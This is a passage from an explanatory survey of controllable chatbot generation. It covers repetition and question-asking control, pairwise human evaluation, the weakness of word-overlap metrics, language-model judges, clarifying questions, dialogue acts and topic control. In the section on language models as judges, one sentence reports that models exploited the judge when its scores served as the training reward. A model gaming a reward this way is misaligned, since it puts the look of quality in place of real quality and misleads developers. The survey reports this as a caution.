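| Interestingness | 2.92 | 2.29 | 2.84 | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Listening | 3.32 | 2.47 | 3.10 | 3.11 | 3.20 |
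| Making sense | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.58 | 3.47 | 3.54 |
| Fluency | 3.36 | 3.09 | 3.53 | 3.54 | 3.45 |
| Inquisitiveness (3 is ideal) | 2.44 | 2.42 | 2.62 | 2.66 | 2.56 |
| Avoiding repetition (out of 3) | 2.79 | 2.08 | 2.86 | 2.81 | 2.84 |
| Humanness | 3.35 | 1.71 | 2.40 | 2.35 | 2.44 |

Reducing repetition helped most. Without control, 47% of the two-word sequences in the bot's replies had already appeared in its earlier replies, compared with 5% in the human data. Cutting the bot's rate below 1% improved all eight scores and closed about 70% of the gap in engagingness between the bot and human partners. A test of single replies would have missed the problem, because a repeated sentence can look reasonable on its own.

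The best rate of question-asking depends on which score one looks at.

| Replies with a question | Engagingness | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.84 | 3.10 |
| 17.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.24 |
| 65.7% | 2.99 | 3.11 |
| 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.94 |
| 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 |

Raters found the bot most engaging at a question rate of 65.7%, more than twice the 28.8% in the human data, and thought it listened best at 48.9%. The engagingness peak is not very certain, because each score has a standard deviation of about 0.1, roughly the difference between the best setting and its neighbours. There is better evidence that asking questions all the time is a mistake, although only 11.9% of raters said that the bot with a 99.5% question rate asked too much.

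Another result makes it less certain that the extra questions caused the gain. A version with stricter repetition control and no control of questions scored 2.97 for engagingness, almost the same as the best question-asking version. See and colleagues discovered this only after they had built the other models on the weaker repetition control, so they never tested question-asking with the stricter one.

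Controlling relatedness did not help. After labelling 100 examples themselves, See and colleagues chose a weight of 5 because they judged that it made the bot less likely to ignore the user. Crowdworkers rated this version slightly lower for listening than the same bot without relatedness control (3.13 against 3.21), and lower for making sense (3.41 against 3.70). The controlled version used rarer words. See and colleagues suspect that slightly nonsensical replies bothered the crowdworkers more than they bothered the researchers, and that generic, unrelated replies bothered them less.

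The most engaging version matched Lost in Conversation, the winner of ConvAI2, with both getting an unadjusted engagingness score of 3.1. Lost in Conversation was built on a model trained on about 985 million words, roughly 12 times as many as See and colleagues used, so on this measure control made up for having less data. However, no version scored above 2.62 on humanness, compared with 3.35 for people, so raters could enjoy a chat while suspecting that their partner was a bot.

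### Is the preferred chat the better one?

These ratings come from paid strangers who had six turns to get to know an invented character. Questions suit that task because each one gives the other person an easy way to use their list of traits. Someone who wants help with a tax form would have little patience for a bot that asked a question in two replies out of three. See and colleagues warn that people may tolerate constant questions less in real social conversations. Six turns may also be too few for a habit to become annoying, and none of the eight rating questions covered whether what the bot said was true.

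What people want from a conversation also depends on whether they are talking to a person or a machine. For *Challenges in Designing Truly Conversational Agents*, Clark, Pantidi and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 university staff and students. The participants valued mutual understanding, trust, active listening and humour in conversations with people. They named similar qualities for talking machines but described them in practical terms, and they questioned the need to bond with a machine. Attitudes may well have changed since these interviews, which predate modern chatbots, but the findings give reason to doubt that a getting-to-know-you task measures what most users want.

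Ratings on a scale can also hide a preference that shows up in a direct comparison. See and colleagues found this with the version that used rarer words. Its interestingness score was only 0.10 above that of the repetition-controlled bot, yet when they showed other workers one conversation from each bot, 75.5% found the one with rarer words more interesting. Raters may use the scale differently, and some may have been scoring the task itself, which limits how interesting any partner can be.

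*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) presents an evaluation method built around such comparisons. A judge sees two whole conversations side by side, each with one speaker in colour and the other in grey, and chooses between the two coloured speakers. The first pair each judge sees has a known answer, and the researchers discard the judgements of anyone who gets it wrong.

Agreement between judges also varied with the wording of the question. Judges agreed 86.7% of the time when asked which speaker they would call more interesting if one had to be interesting and the other boring, but only 69.6% of the time when asked which speaker was more boring. Each wording had about 20 judgements, all on one pair of conversations, so small differences between wordings mean little, but this one is large enough to take seriously.

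To measure engagingness, Li, Weston and Roller asked judges "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" about the saved conversations of See and colleagues and about other chatbots. The question-asking bot beat the repetition-controlled one in 58% of comparisons but lost to the bot with rarer words in 59%. The question-asking bot also ranked below the ConvAI2 winner, although their direct comparison was nearly even, at 52% to 48%.

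The question-asking bot had narrowly been the most engaging version in the original study. The new judges read conversations instead of taking part in them, and chose a partner for a long talk. Being asked about yourself is probably more fun than watching a bot ask someone else questions, though the change in ranking could also be partly chance.

Pairwise judging can also save money, because each bot can talk to itself and people only need to read the conversations. Judging these self-chats gave almost the same ranking as judging chats with people. The exception was an entry from the company Hugging Face, whose self-chats quickly became unnatural and which dropped to last place.

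### Why word overlap is a poor guide

The Hugging Face entry won the automatic part of ConvAI2, while Lost in Conversation won with human judges. See and colleagues' uncontrolled bot repeated itself constantly, but it would have come fourth of 26 on the automatic measures. Those measures test one reply at a time after a conversation between two people, so the bot has no earlier replies of its own to repeat.

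A good reply can score zero, as in the balcony example. This is more likely in open conversation than in translation, because a good reply may share neither words nor content with the reference. Counting shared words can also reward a bad reply. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, give a reference reply that begins "Yes, I love going to Disney World". The same reply with "No" in place of "Yes" scores 89 out of 100 on BLEU, although it contradicts the reference and barely makes sense.

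They also re-examined LAPDOG, a system that adds retrieved stories to a chatbot's persona. Its makers had trained and tested it with overlap measures, but their code had dropped some turns from the conversations and assigned others to the wrong speaker. With the full conversations restored, LAPDOG scored higher than a simpler model on word-overlap F1 (18.1 against 17.2), but the human raters scored it lower (2.45 against 2.83 out of 5). The difference in human ratings was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the stories brought no visible benefit.

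The two raters' scores correlated at 0.44 with each other, but at only 0.15 and 0.02 with BLEU (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation). The test covered only 20 conversations, and Traum was one of the raters, though he did not know which system wrote each reply. *DRE* (2025) reports the same pattern on three datasets, including PersonaChat, where overlap measures correlated below 0.4 with human scores and most measures based on large language models exceeded 0.6.

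### Language models as judges

A language model can detect repetition or contradictions across a whole conversation, so it is an obvious replacement for word counting. Its agreement with people's judgements varies widely from one test to another.

How closely language-model judges match human raters depends on the type of conversation and the quality being rated. In *MultiTalk* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B reached correlations of at least 0.84 with human raters on conversations among several speakers. In *ChatChecker* (2025), GPT-4o reached 0.68 on casual chats, but only 0.22 to 0.27 on satisfaction with task-oriented conversations. *StoryMI* (2026) tested judges on therapeutic dialogues and found correlations of 0.33 for depth and 0.36 for progress, but below 0.10 for coherence, naturalness and empathy. The judges did just as badly on whether the therapist kept to the intended method.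 Human raters agreed well with each other on that point, so the question was clear enough to answer and the judges were getting it wrong.

Using a stronger model as the judge does not necessarily solve this. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) found that scores from its best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 with people's ratings of intentionality and style. It also gives examples of models that learned to exploit the judge when its scores were used as the training reward. A judge may therefore be good enough to compare finished systems but still be unsafe to use as a training reward.

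Judges have particular trouble predicting what the participants themselves thought. In *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had students talk to six chatbots for about 15 turns and rate them on ten qualities. The judges were all small open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.38 with the students' ratings of overall quality, and an average of 0.17 across the ten qualities. That average ignores minus signs, so it counts negative correlations as agreement. With the signs restored, it drops to 0.12. All the judges also favoured a model from Mistral that the students had ranked much lower, so a developer who relied on them could have picked the wrong chatbot.

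Results may vary between studies partly because of how different the compared conversations are. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who had rated them afterwards. When a pair had one conversation from the most successful group and one from the least successful, the best judge identified the better one 94% of the time. On more ordinary pairs, no judge exceeded 67%, and always choosing the longer conversation scored 61%.

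When Züfle and colleagues had four judge models compare two conversations directly, two of the models picked whichever came first about 90% of the time. In calls about booking flights, people agreed with each other on which agent had handled the task better in 84% of comparisons. The best judge agreed with people in 65%, no better than always choosing the shorter call. These judges too were fairly small open models, so larger ones might do better, but developers should check any judge against people on the same kind of conversation before relying on it.

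### Assistants that ask before they answer

Recent user studies test question-asking more practically, with assistants that ask in order to help. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a health assistant that asked clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. In a blinded study, 130 people used both for a health question of their own. They preferred the assistant that asked more questions for helpfulness, relevance, tailoring and understanding their goal.

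However, the participants had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which assistant they would choose next time. The new assistant displayed its questions and answer in separate columns, so some of the preference may be due to the layout. In an earlier round, which scattered questions through long answers, only one participant answered the questions directly. The participants judged how useful the answers felt, but Sayres and colleagues did not test whether the answers were correct.

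In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with an assistant's answers. They asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, that had several fixed requirements. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Each participant saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement. For instance, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might be offered one they could fit, but that took two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

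People who had answered questions were more satisfied than the other group (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and felt that the assistant understood them better. But they spent less time reviewing each answer (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty answers unchanged (52%, compared with 39%).

People who were asked questions had some reason to be more satisfied, because the assistant's answers fit their preferences better. They also accepted more of the correct answers, 76% compared with 61% in the other group. But both groups received the same share of faulty answers, so the higher ratings did not mean fewer mistakes. Zheng and colleagues cannot tell whether people became less careful because the assistant had asked them something or because the answer then reflected what they had said. They were more likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision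 they had just discussed, accepting 60% of answers with an error there, compared with 43% when the error was in a part the assistant had not asked about.

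## Dialogue acts: controlling what a reply does

An utterance's dialogue act is what it does in the conversation, which the philosopher J. L. Austin called its illocutionary force. Controlling a chatbot with dialogue acts requires training conversations labelled with acts, a policy that picks an act for each turn, and a generator that writes a reply performing that act. A mistake in any of these three parts can spoil the reply.

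### The same words can be different acts

*Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*, by Stolcke, Ries and colleagues, used 42 dialogue act labels for telephone conversations between strangers. Eight linguistics students labelled 205,000 utterances. Plain statements made up 36% of them, and backchannels (short signals like "uh-huh" that encourage the other person to carry on) made up 19%. Only 2% were yes-no questions and less than 0.1% were apologies, so a model trained on this data has very few examples of some acts to learn from.

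The grammar of an utterance often points to the wrong label.

| Utterance | Grammar | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Yeah", after "So do you go to college right now?" | One word | Answer |
| "Yeah", after "Oh, good for you" | One word | Backchannel |
| "so you're a senior now" | Statement | Question |
| "Why don't you go first" | Question | Directive |
| "Is that right?" | Question | Backchannel |

Context settles most of these cases, but some remain ambiguous. If somebody asks the tomato grower "Have you got a bigger pot?", they may want to know, or they may be advising the grower to buy one. Intonation can help, but text chat has none. Stolcke and colleagues estimate that hearing the recordings would have changed up to 10% of the labels for backchannels and agreements, which look alike in a transcript.

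Researchers measure how well labellers agree with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The students chose the same label for 84% of utterances. With these label frequencies, they would agree on about 20% by chance, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.80, which is high. An automatic tagger working from the transcripts chose the right label 71% of the time.

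Other researchers use fewer labels. One of the label sets in *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs* (2025) has only four acts: inform, question, directive and commissive (a promise or an offer). *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) uses six moves suited to arguments, including conceding a point and withdrawing one. Under this scheme, "Parking is expensive" is a claim if it opens the discussion, but a supporting reason if it answers "Why should we take the bus?" The language model that assigns the labels therefore also reads the two preceding turns. A short list of acts is easier to apply, but it gives a designer fewer ways to control a reply.

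### Acts combined with a hidden variable

Zhao and colleagues used the 42 telephone labels in the version of their variational model that predicts an act before writing a reply. To test it, they needed several acceptable replies to each message, so they searched other conversations on the same topic and kept the replies that a classifier judged suitable, which added almost seven per message. The acceptable replies to a message covered 4.2 different acts on average. This number is rough because the classifier was right only 71% of the time, but it suggests that a speaker usually has several reasonable acts to choose from.

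Each model then wrote several replies to every message. For the plain model, 51.4% of the acceptable replies had an act that also appeared in the model's replies. Adding the hidden variable raised this to 60.4%, and it was 59.8% once act labels were added too. The labels improved the wording, raising the matching score for sequences of up to four words from 0.248 to 0.272.

### Keeping or changing the subject

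In *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, Xu, Wu and Wu (2018) wanted a policy that could keep a casual chat going. They reduced the telephone labels to seven acts, most of which also record whether the speaker stays on the current subject or moves to a new one. Apart from the thanks, the examples are replies to "I plan to have a tour in Tokyo this summer" or, for the answers, to "when are you going to Tokyo?"

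| Act | Share of utterances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain, statement | 55.8% | "there are many good places in Tokyo" |
| Maintain, question | 11.7% | "where are you going to stay in Tokyo?" |
| Maintain, answer | 12.2% | "this summer" |
| Switch, statement | 12.4% | "I plan to study English this summer" |
| Switch, question | 4.8% | "When will your summer vacation start?" |
| Switch, answer | 2.0% | The speaker doesn't know yet, because of a maths exam |
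| Other | 1.1% | "thanks for your help" |

The conversations came from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum. Three native speakers labelled 500 of them, with a kappa of 0.45. Given the shares in the table, chance agreement would be about 36%, so two annotators chose the same act for roughly 65% of utterances. One labelled example shows why they disagreed. Two people are discussing the sunset at the Great Wall when one says it was very crowded on their last visit. The annotator marked this as a change of subject, although both speakers are still talking about the Great Wall.

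The labelled conversations with at least one change of subject lasted 8.4 turns on average, compared with 7 for the rest. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that changing the subject keeps people talking. But longer conversations also have more turns in which the subject can change, which may explain part of the difference.

A tagger trained on the labelled conversations reads an utterance, the one before it and the act it assigned to that earlier utterance. It was right 70.1% of the time, which is better than the roughly 56% it would have scored by always choosing "maintain, statement", but far from reliable. It then labelled the approximately 69 million utterances in 9 million training conversations, and at that accuracy roughly 20 million of the labels are wrong.

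The chatbot has a policy network and a generation network. The policy network takes as input the conversation so far, together with the act of each turn, and assigns a probability to each of the seven acts. The system puts the most probable act before the last two turns as a special word, and the generation network produces a reply from this text. This is conditional training with a learned policy added. Both networks are trained on the same human conversations, the policy network to predict the next act and the generation network to predict the words.

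### Teaching the policy by self-play

In the training data, 45% of conversations had no more than five turns, and a policy that imitates people also imitates these short conversations. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the policy further by having two copies of the chatbot talk to each other for up to 20 turns. They kept the generation network fixed so that its language would not drift from human language.

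To judge an act, the program plays out ten possible continuations of the conversation and computes a reward:

reward = 0.67 × average length + 0.33 × average relevance

Length is the number of turns before the conversation starts repeating itself or reaches the limit. A separate network, trained on 30 million conversations, scores how relevant each reply is to what came before. Training then makes an act more probable if it leads to higher rewards than the average for all seven acts.

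The reward weights heavily favour longer conversations. If relevance runs from 0 to 1, the largest improvement in it adds 0.33 to the reward, while one extra turn adds 0.67. A policy can therefore earn a higher reward by choosing an act that makes the replies less relevant, as long as the conversation lasts at least one turn longer.

### Did acts make the replies better?

Three people rated replies to 1,000 test conversations. A reply scored 0 if it was irrelevant, nonsensical or ungrammatical, 1 if it was usable but not very informative, and 2 if it was informative and interesting. The last column gives the average length of chats with people, which Xu and colleagues measured for three of the models.

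| Model | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Mean | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 47.8% | 47.8% | 4.4% | 0.57 | – |
| Hidden variable, no acts | 34.9% | 47.1% | 18.0% | 0.83 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, no acts | 39.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% | 0.75 | 4.54 |
| Acts | 27.9% | 47.5% | 24.4% | 0.96 | 5.24 |
| Acts and reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 38.6% | 27.3% | 0.93 | 5.58 |

The ratings are good evidence that acts helped. The plain model is nearly the same generator without an act, and adding acts produced many more top-rated replies and far fewer bad ones. The act-guided model also beat the best of the older systems on both measures.

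Reinforcement learning is harder to defend because it slightly lowered the mean rating. It raised the share of top-rated replies by 3 percentage points, but also raised the share of bad ones by 6. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy traded some relevance for longer conversations.

In self-play, reinforcement learning lengthened conversations from an average of 7.36 turns to 7.87, entirely because more of them changed the subject. Conversations with at least one change of subject were longer than those without, and their share rose from 65.4% to 94.4%. Average length fell within both groups, from 8.66 turns to 8.18 for conversations with a change and from 4.78 to 2.67 for those without one.

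Longer chats are also weak evidence of better ones. Length was the main part of the reward, so the final model was tested on what it had been trained to do. Chats with people ended when the tester felt the chat could not continue or when the bot repeated itself, and a bot can easily avoid repetition by changing the subject. The testers did not rate how much they enjoyed the chats. Each tester had 100 chats with every bot, but five testers are too few to show much about how other people would react.

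Overlap with the human reply barely changed. BLEU on one- and two-word sequences was 1.83 for the best older system, 2.07 with acts and 2.12 after reinforcement learning, and Xu and colleagues do not count the gains as significant. A bot that changes the subject will often use different words from the human reply, so the small gain in BLEU does little to contradict the ratings. Variety improved much more clearly, with distinct-2 rising from 0.225 to 0.466 and then 0.503.

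The evaluation leaves out control accuracy, which is how often a reply performs the act the policy chose. The acts did change the replies, however. Statements meant to change the subject averaged 8.2 words, 16.8% of them new to the conversation, while questions meant to stay on the subject averaged 5.2 words, 3.8% of them new.

In one test conversation, two people try to arrange a meal until one says they are on holiday. The plain model replied "I think so". The act-guided model talked about being back from Xiamen and wanting noodles, and after reinforcement learning it asked about plans for the holiday. Both act-guided versions had chosen to change the subject. An engineer can see that choice and replace it with another act. Choosing a statement that stays on the subject produces "I thought you were at work".

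### The cost of choosing the wrong act

In research on emotional support, dialogue acts are usually called "strategies". A standard collection of 1,053 conversations between people with a problem and their supporters has eight of them, including paraphrasing, reassurance, giving suggestions and self-disclosure (talking about one's own experience). Choosing the wrong strategy matters more here than in small talk, because someone who wants to be heard may not welcome advice.

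Liu and Kilicoglu (2022), in *Commonsense-Aware Prompting for Controllable Empathetic Dialogue Generation*, compared a system's replies when it has the right strategy with its replies when it has to guess. They used BART, a text-generation model from 2019, and COMET-BART, a version trained to infer everyday causes and reactions. FUDGE steered the replies towards a strategy by adjusting the word scores. They scored the replies using BLEU on one- and two-word sequences.

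| Set-up | BART | COMET-BART |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.74 | 6.73 |
| Correct strategy, no FUDGE | 5.02 | 3.83 |
| Correct strategy with FUDGE | 7.46 | 5.76 |
| Strategy from a separate classifier, with FUDGE | 5.53 | 1.71 |
| Classifier trained jointly with the model, no FUDGE | 8.19 | 3.90 |
| Classifier trained jointly with the model, with FUDGE | 5.83 | 2.11 |

FUDGE helped both models when given the correct strategy. But the correct strategy is an oracle signal, and the separate classifier identified it only 18.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among eight strategies. With this classifier, BART's score fell just below that of the unsteered model, and COMET-BART lost three quarters of its score. BART's score for sequences of up to four words rose, though, from 1.18 to 1.86.

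The language models themselves were already better predictors, generating the correct strategy name about 31% of the time.

These scores are a poor measure of strategy control. BART scored highest without FUDGE to enforce the strategy and with the jointly trained classifier, which was right only 16.3% of the time. COMET-BART scored higher with no steering than with the correct strategy. Liu and Kilicoglu suggest that the joint training itself made BART more adaptable. They used only automatic measures, so nobody judged whether the replies were supportive.

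### Describing the act in words

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting*, described each act in a sentence in the prompt instead of training a model on labelled replies. They used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long surpassed. The prompt describes the situation, then gives the conversation so far. A sentence before each of the system's turns describes the act, for example that the therapist paraphrases the patient's situation. The prompt ends with a description of the act for the next reply. As in Retcon, the earlier turns serve as examples of how to follow these descriptions.

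Crowdworkers judged whether each reply from the prompted model and from models trained on labelled replies used the intended strategy. The comparison used 100 turns from the emotional support conversations and 100 from conversations in which one person persuades another to give to charity.

| Conversations | Trained model | Human reply | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 81% | 85% | 88% |
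| Persuasion | 88% | 83% | 89% |

Only the difference between 81% and 88% was statistically significant. The human column shows how noisy the test is, because those replies should in theory all match their labels. Some of the labels are probably wrong, as are some of the crowdworkers' judgements. In 17 comparisons, a crowdworker said that the human reply did not match its label, and in 13 of those the same crowdworker accepted the prompted reply.

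For emotional support, people preferred the prompted replies to the human ones in 64% of direct comparisons. The human supporters were crowdworkers, and Chen, Yu and colleagues do not expect the model to do better than expert therapists.

People found a complete persuasion chatbot more convincing with the prompted model than with a trained generator (4.29 out of 5, compared with 3.77). Both versions used the same policy, and ratings of how much the bot had pressured people hardly differed.

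These results are much better than the 40% Llama 2 achieved with a bare instruction in Shin and colleagues' experiment. The studies used different models, acts and judges, so the stage directions may explain only part of the gap. In every test by Chen, Yu and colleagues, something other than the model supplied the strategy.

### Models with favourite strategies

A large language model can also choose the dialogue act. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which such models often chose an unsuitable support strategy and relied on the same few whatever the situation. GPT-5-mini predicted poorly in Rudolph and colleagues' counselling test, which suggests a similar weakness.

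Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model defaults to the strategies it favours when it has only partly learned which one fits. To find such cases, they have the model answer the same conversation several times and record how often it picks the human supporter's strategy. They call a conversation highly known if the model always picks that strategy, unknown if it never does, and weakly known otherwise.

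Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for the share of correct choices and, separately, based on the entropy of the choices, which rises as they become more varied. The entropy reward is larger for consistent choices in known and weakly known conversations, and for varied choices in unknown ones, so that the model has a chance of finding a strategy it would normally ignore.

Suppose a model picks the right strategy in six of ten attempts and the same wrong strategy in the other four. It earns 0.6 for accuracy. Its entropy is 32% of the maximum for eight strategies, so it earns 0.68 for consistency. If it picked that wrong strategy all ten times, it would earn nothing for accuracy or consistency. A further term penalises the model for moving too far from where it started.

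With two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this training gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning and several prompting methods. It still treats the human supporter's choice as the only correct one, so it may teach the model to avoid other strategies that would have worked.

### When to ask for clarification

A model that can write a good question may still not ask one when it should. Users are also leaving more for the model to work out. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that the share explicitly stating the requested action fell by 14.9 percentage points.

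*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studies the acts people use to make sure they understand each other. A clarification resolves an ambiguity, a follow-up asks for more information, and a repair corrects a misunderstanding. Even the researchers often disagreed at first about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. In real conversations with chatbots, users clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2% of theirs. Users also asked almost 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did.

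This comparison may make the models look worse than they are, because users and assistants have different jobs. In a collection where people played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2% of turns. The rate at which users had to correct the assistant is better evidence of a problem. They did so in 18% of their turns with a chatbot and 3% with a person. The models also tended to make up for not asking by giving more than the user had asked for, which they did in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people playing assistants.

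Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 opening messages sent by real users. Some of these, such as "I need to remove a heart", make little sense without clarification. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, responded suitably to 96% of the messages that needed no question, but took the initiative in only 2% of those that called for it.

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 54% overall when a second program predicted which messages would cause trouble and added an instruction to ask a question. The other models averaged 23%. But the test favours this method, because the same kind of predictor had selected the test messages. On ordinary messages, the predictor was only modestly better than chance.

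Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, found the same habit in longer conversations. All ten models tended to answer too early, and their decisions got worse as the conversation went on. When a simulated user was vague, contradictory or wrong, the scoring usually required the model to ask again. That rule is debatable, because after two vague answers many people would rather have a reply based on a stated guess than face another question.

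*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefits of asking clarifying questions against the drawbacks. Each conversation starts with an ambiguous request, such as a question about a contestant who could be either of two people, and a simulated user has one meaning in mind. The model earns 1 point if it finds that meaning. It loses points for the text it generates and for unhelpful questions, such as ones that do not separate the possible meanings.

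| Model | Found the meaning | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.27 |

K2-V2 rarely asked questions and usually missed the meaning. Llama 4 Scout found the meaning as well as GPT-4.1 did but needed almost twice as many questions. K2-Think V2 used most of its five allowed questions and still did worse than both Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1. Its long outputs account for most of its negative score. The score depends on how heavily Ta and colleagues penalized text length, and an assistant for medical questions might reasonably ask more questions.

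Adding an explanation of good clarification to the prompt barely changed Qwen 3.5 Flash's success rate, which went from 71.1% to 71.5%. The user's behaviour had a larger effect. With a vague user, the same model asked nearly twice as many questions and found the meaning 67.1% of the time.

Changing how a model takes part in a conversation may steer its replies more than adding instructions does. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the model send each reply as a tool call, as it would to run a web search, and receive the other person's answer as the tool's result. The model also keeps its earlier reasoning, which chat systems often discard between turns. The idea is that training on long tasks with tools has taught models to pursue a goal step by step, and that the tool format brings out this habit in conversation.

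An automatic judge's overall rating of emotional support rose from 1.69 to 1.90 out of 4 for Qwen3.8-Flash and from 1.72 to 1.92 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Keeping Qwen's earlier reasoning in an ordinary chat lowered its rating to 1.61, so keeping the reasoning does not alone explain the gain. Both models scored slightly lower for sounding human.

Chen, Lin and colleagues also read 18 of the tool-format conversations closely. In 13 of them, the model's questions drew out new information, and in 7 its next reply used that information to offer concrete help. In ordinary chat with reasoning, the first happened in 2 of 18 conversations and the second in none. These conversations came from three situations chosen because the tool format had done well in them, and the people seeking support were simulated. Across all 331 situations, the change in strategy was smaller. The model reflected the person's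 feelings 8.1 percentage points less often in the last three of its five turns, and made suggestions 5.4 points more often in the final turn.

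## Topics: controlling what a reply is about

A dialogue act such as "ask a question" doesn't specify what the reply is about. A topic signal is meant to do that, but researchers use "topic" to mean four things: a category such as gardening, a set of words typical of a subject, a target subject that the chatbot should steer the conversation toward over several turns, and a limit on which subjects it may discuss.

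Suppose a garden shop's chatbot replies to the message about growing tomatoes on a balcony: "Use big pots with plenty of compost. Your landlord can't legally stop you."

| Sense of "topic" | Signal | Does the reply comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Gardening | Yes |
| Typical words | Pots, compost, seeds, watering | Yes, it uses two of them |
| Target | Barbecues, which the shop also sells | Not yet |
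| Boundary | No legal advice | No |

A researcher who sorts replies by category would count this one as a success. The shop's lawyer would not.

### Giving a chatbot something to say

In *Topic Aware Neural Response Generation*, Xing, Wu and colleagues (2016) gave a chatbot a list of words people tend to use when they discuss the same subject, to replace dull replies such as "me too". The model, TA-Seq2Seq, is long out of date, but each step of the method is easy to follow.

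The words come from a separate statistical model, which groups words into 200 topics according to how they occur together in 30 million posts on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. The model automatically assigns each incoming message to one topic and supplies up to 100 of that topic's most probable words, leaving out very common ones such as "thank". Each word is represented by a list of numbers, one per topic, giving the share of the word's occurrences that the model assigned to that topic. A word assigned 80 times to skin care and 20 times to weather would have 0.8 for skin care and 0.2 for weather.

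TA-Seq2Seq then writes the reply using attention, a method for deciding how much each piece of the input counts at each step. It calculates one set of weights for the words of the message and another for the topic words. The topic weights also depend on a summary of the whole message, so for "My skin is so dry", "moisturise" should get a larger weight than "lipstick". The weighted averages of the message words and the topic words both influence the next word of the reply.

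Finally, topic words receive extra probability:

p(word) = p_V(word) + p_K(word)

The first part covers the whole vocabulary, and the second is a bonus that is zero for any word not on the topic list. Suppose "too" scores 2 and "moisturise" scores 1 before the program rescales the scores to add up to 1. Their probabilities would be 0.67 and 0.33. If "moisturise" gets a bonus of 1, both probabilities become 0.5. In weighted decoding a designer sets the bonus, but here the model learns from its training conversations how large to make it for a given message and partly written reply.

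Xing and colleagues trained the model on 5 million message-reply pairs from Baidu Tieba, the forum that Xu and colleagues also used. Three people rated the replies to 1,000 test messages.

| Model | Informative and interesting | Usable but dull | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No topic words | 32.3% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| No topic words, with Li and colleagues' score against bland replies | 33.1% | 34.8% | 32.1% |
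| Topic words without attention | 35.9% | 29.3% | 34.8% |
| Topic words with attention | 42.3% | 27.6% | 30.0% |
| Attention and extra probability | 44.7% | 24.9% | 30.4% |

Attention produced most of the gain, and the extra probability added only 2.4 percentage points. Almost all of the gain came from turning dull replies into interesting ones. The share of unusable replies, which were irrelevant or badly written, stayed at about 30%, so these ratings give no sign that a list of topic words helps a model avoid them.

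### Topics inside a hidden variable

In variational models such as Zhao and colleagues', randomly sampling the hidden variable z can produce a reply that strays from the conversation. Wang, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Topic Enhanced Controllable CVAE for Dialogue Generation (Student Abstract)*, tried to prevent this by tying z to the topic.

Their program collects the nouns and names from the conversation so far, filters out words that could occur in any conversation, and averages the representations of the rest into one topic vector. Both networks that propose values of z receive this vector, so the values they propose depend on the topic as well as the context. The decoder also has a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that it recalculates for every word and multiplies by z. When the gate is close to 0, the randomly drawn z has almost no effect on that word.

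Wang and colleagues tested the model on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations, and on film subtitles. They measured relevance with BLEU and diversity with distinct-2.

| Model | DailyDialog: BLEU | distinct-2 | Subtitles: BLEU | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden variable | 10.30 | 0.050 | 7.53 | 0.014 |
| Hidden variable, no topic | 14.99 | 0.188 | 12.16 | 0.224 |
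| Topic in the decoder only | 15.63 | 0.204 | 12.59 | 0.249 |
| Full model | 16.15 | 0.204 | 12.41 | 0.262 |

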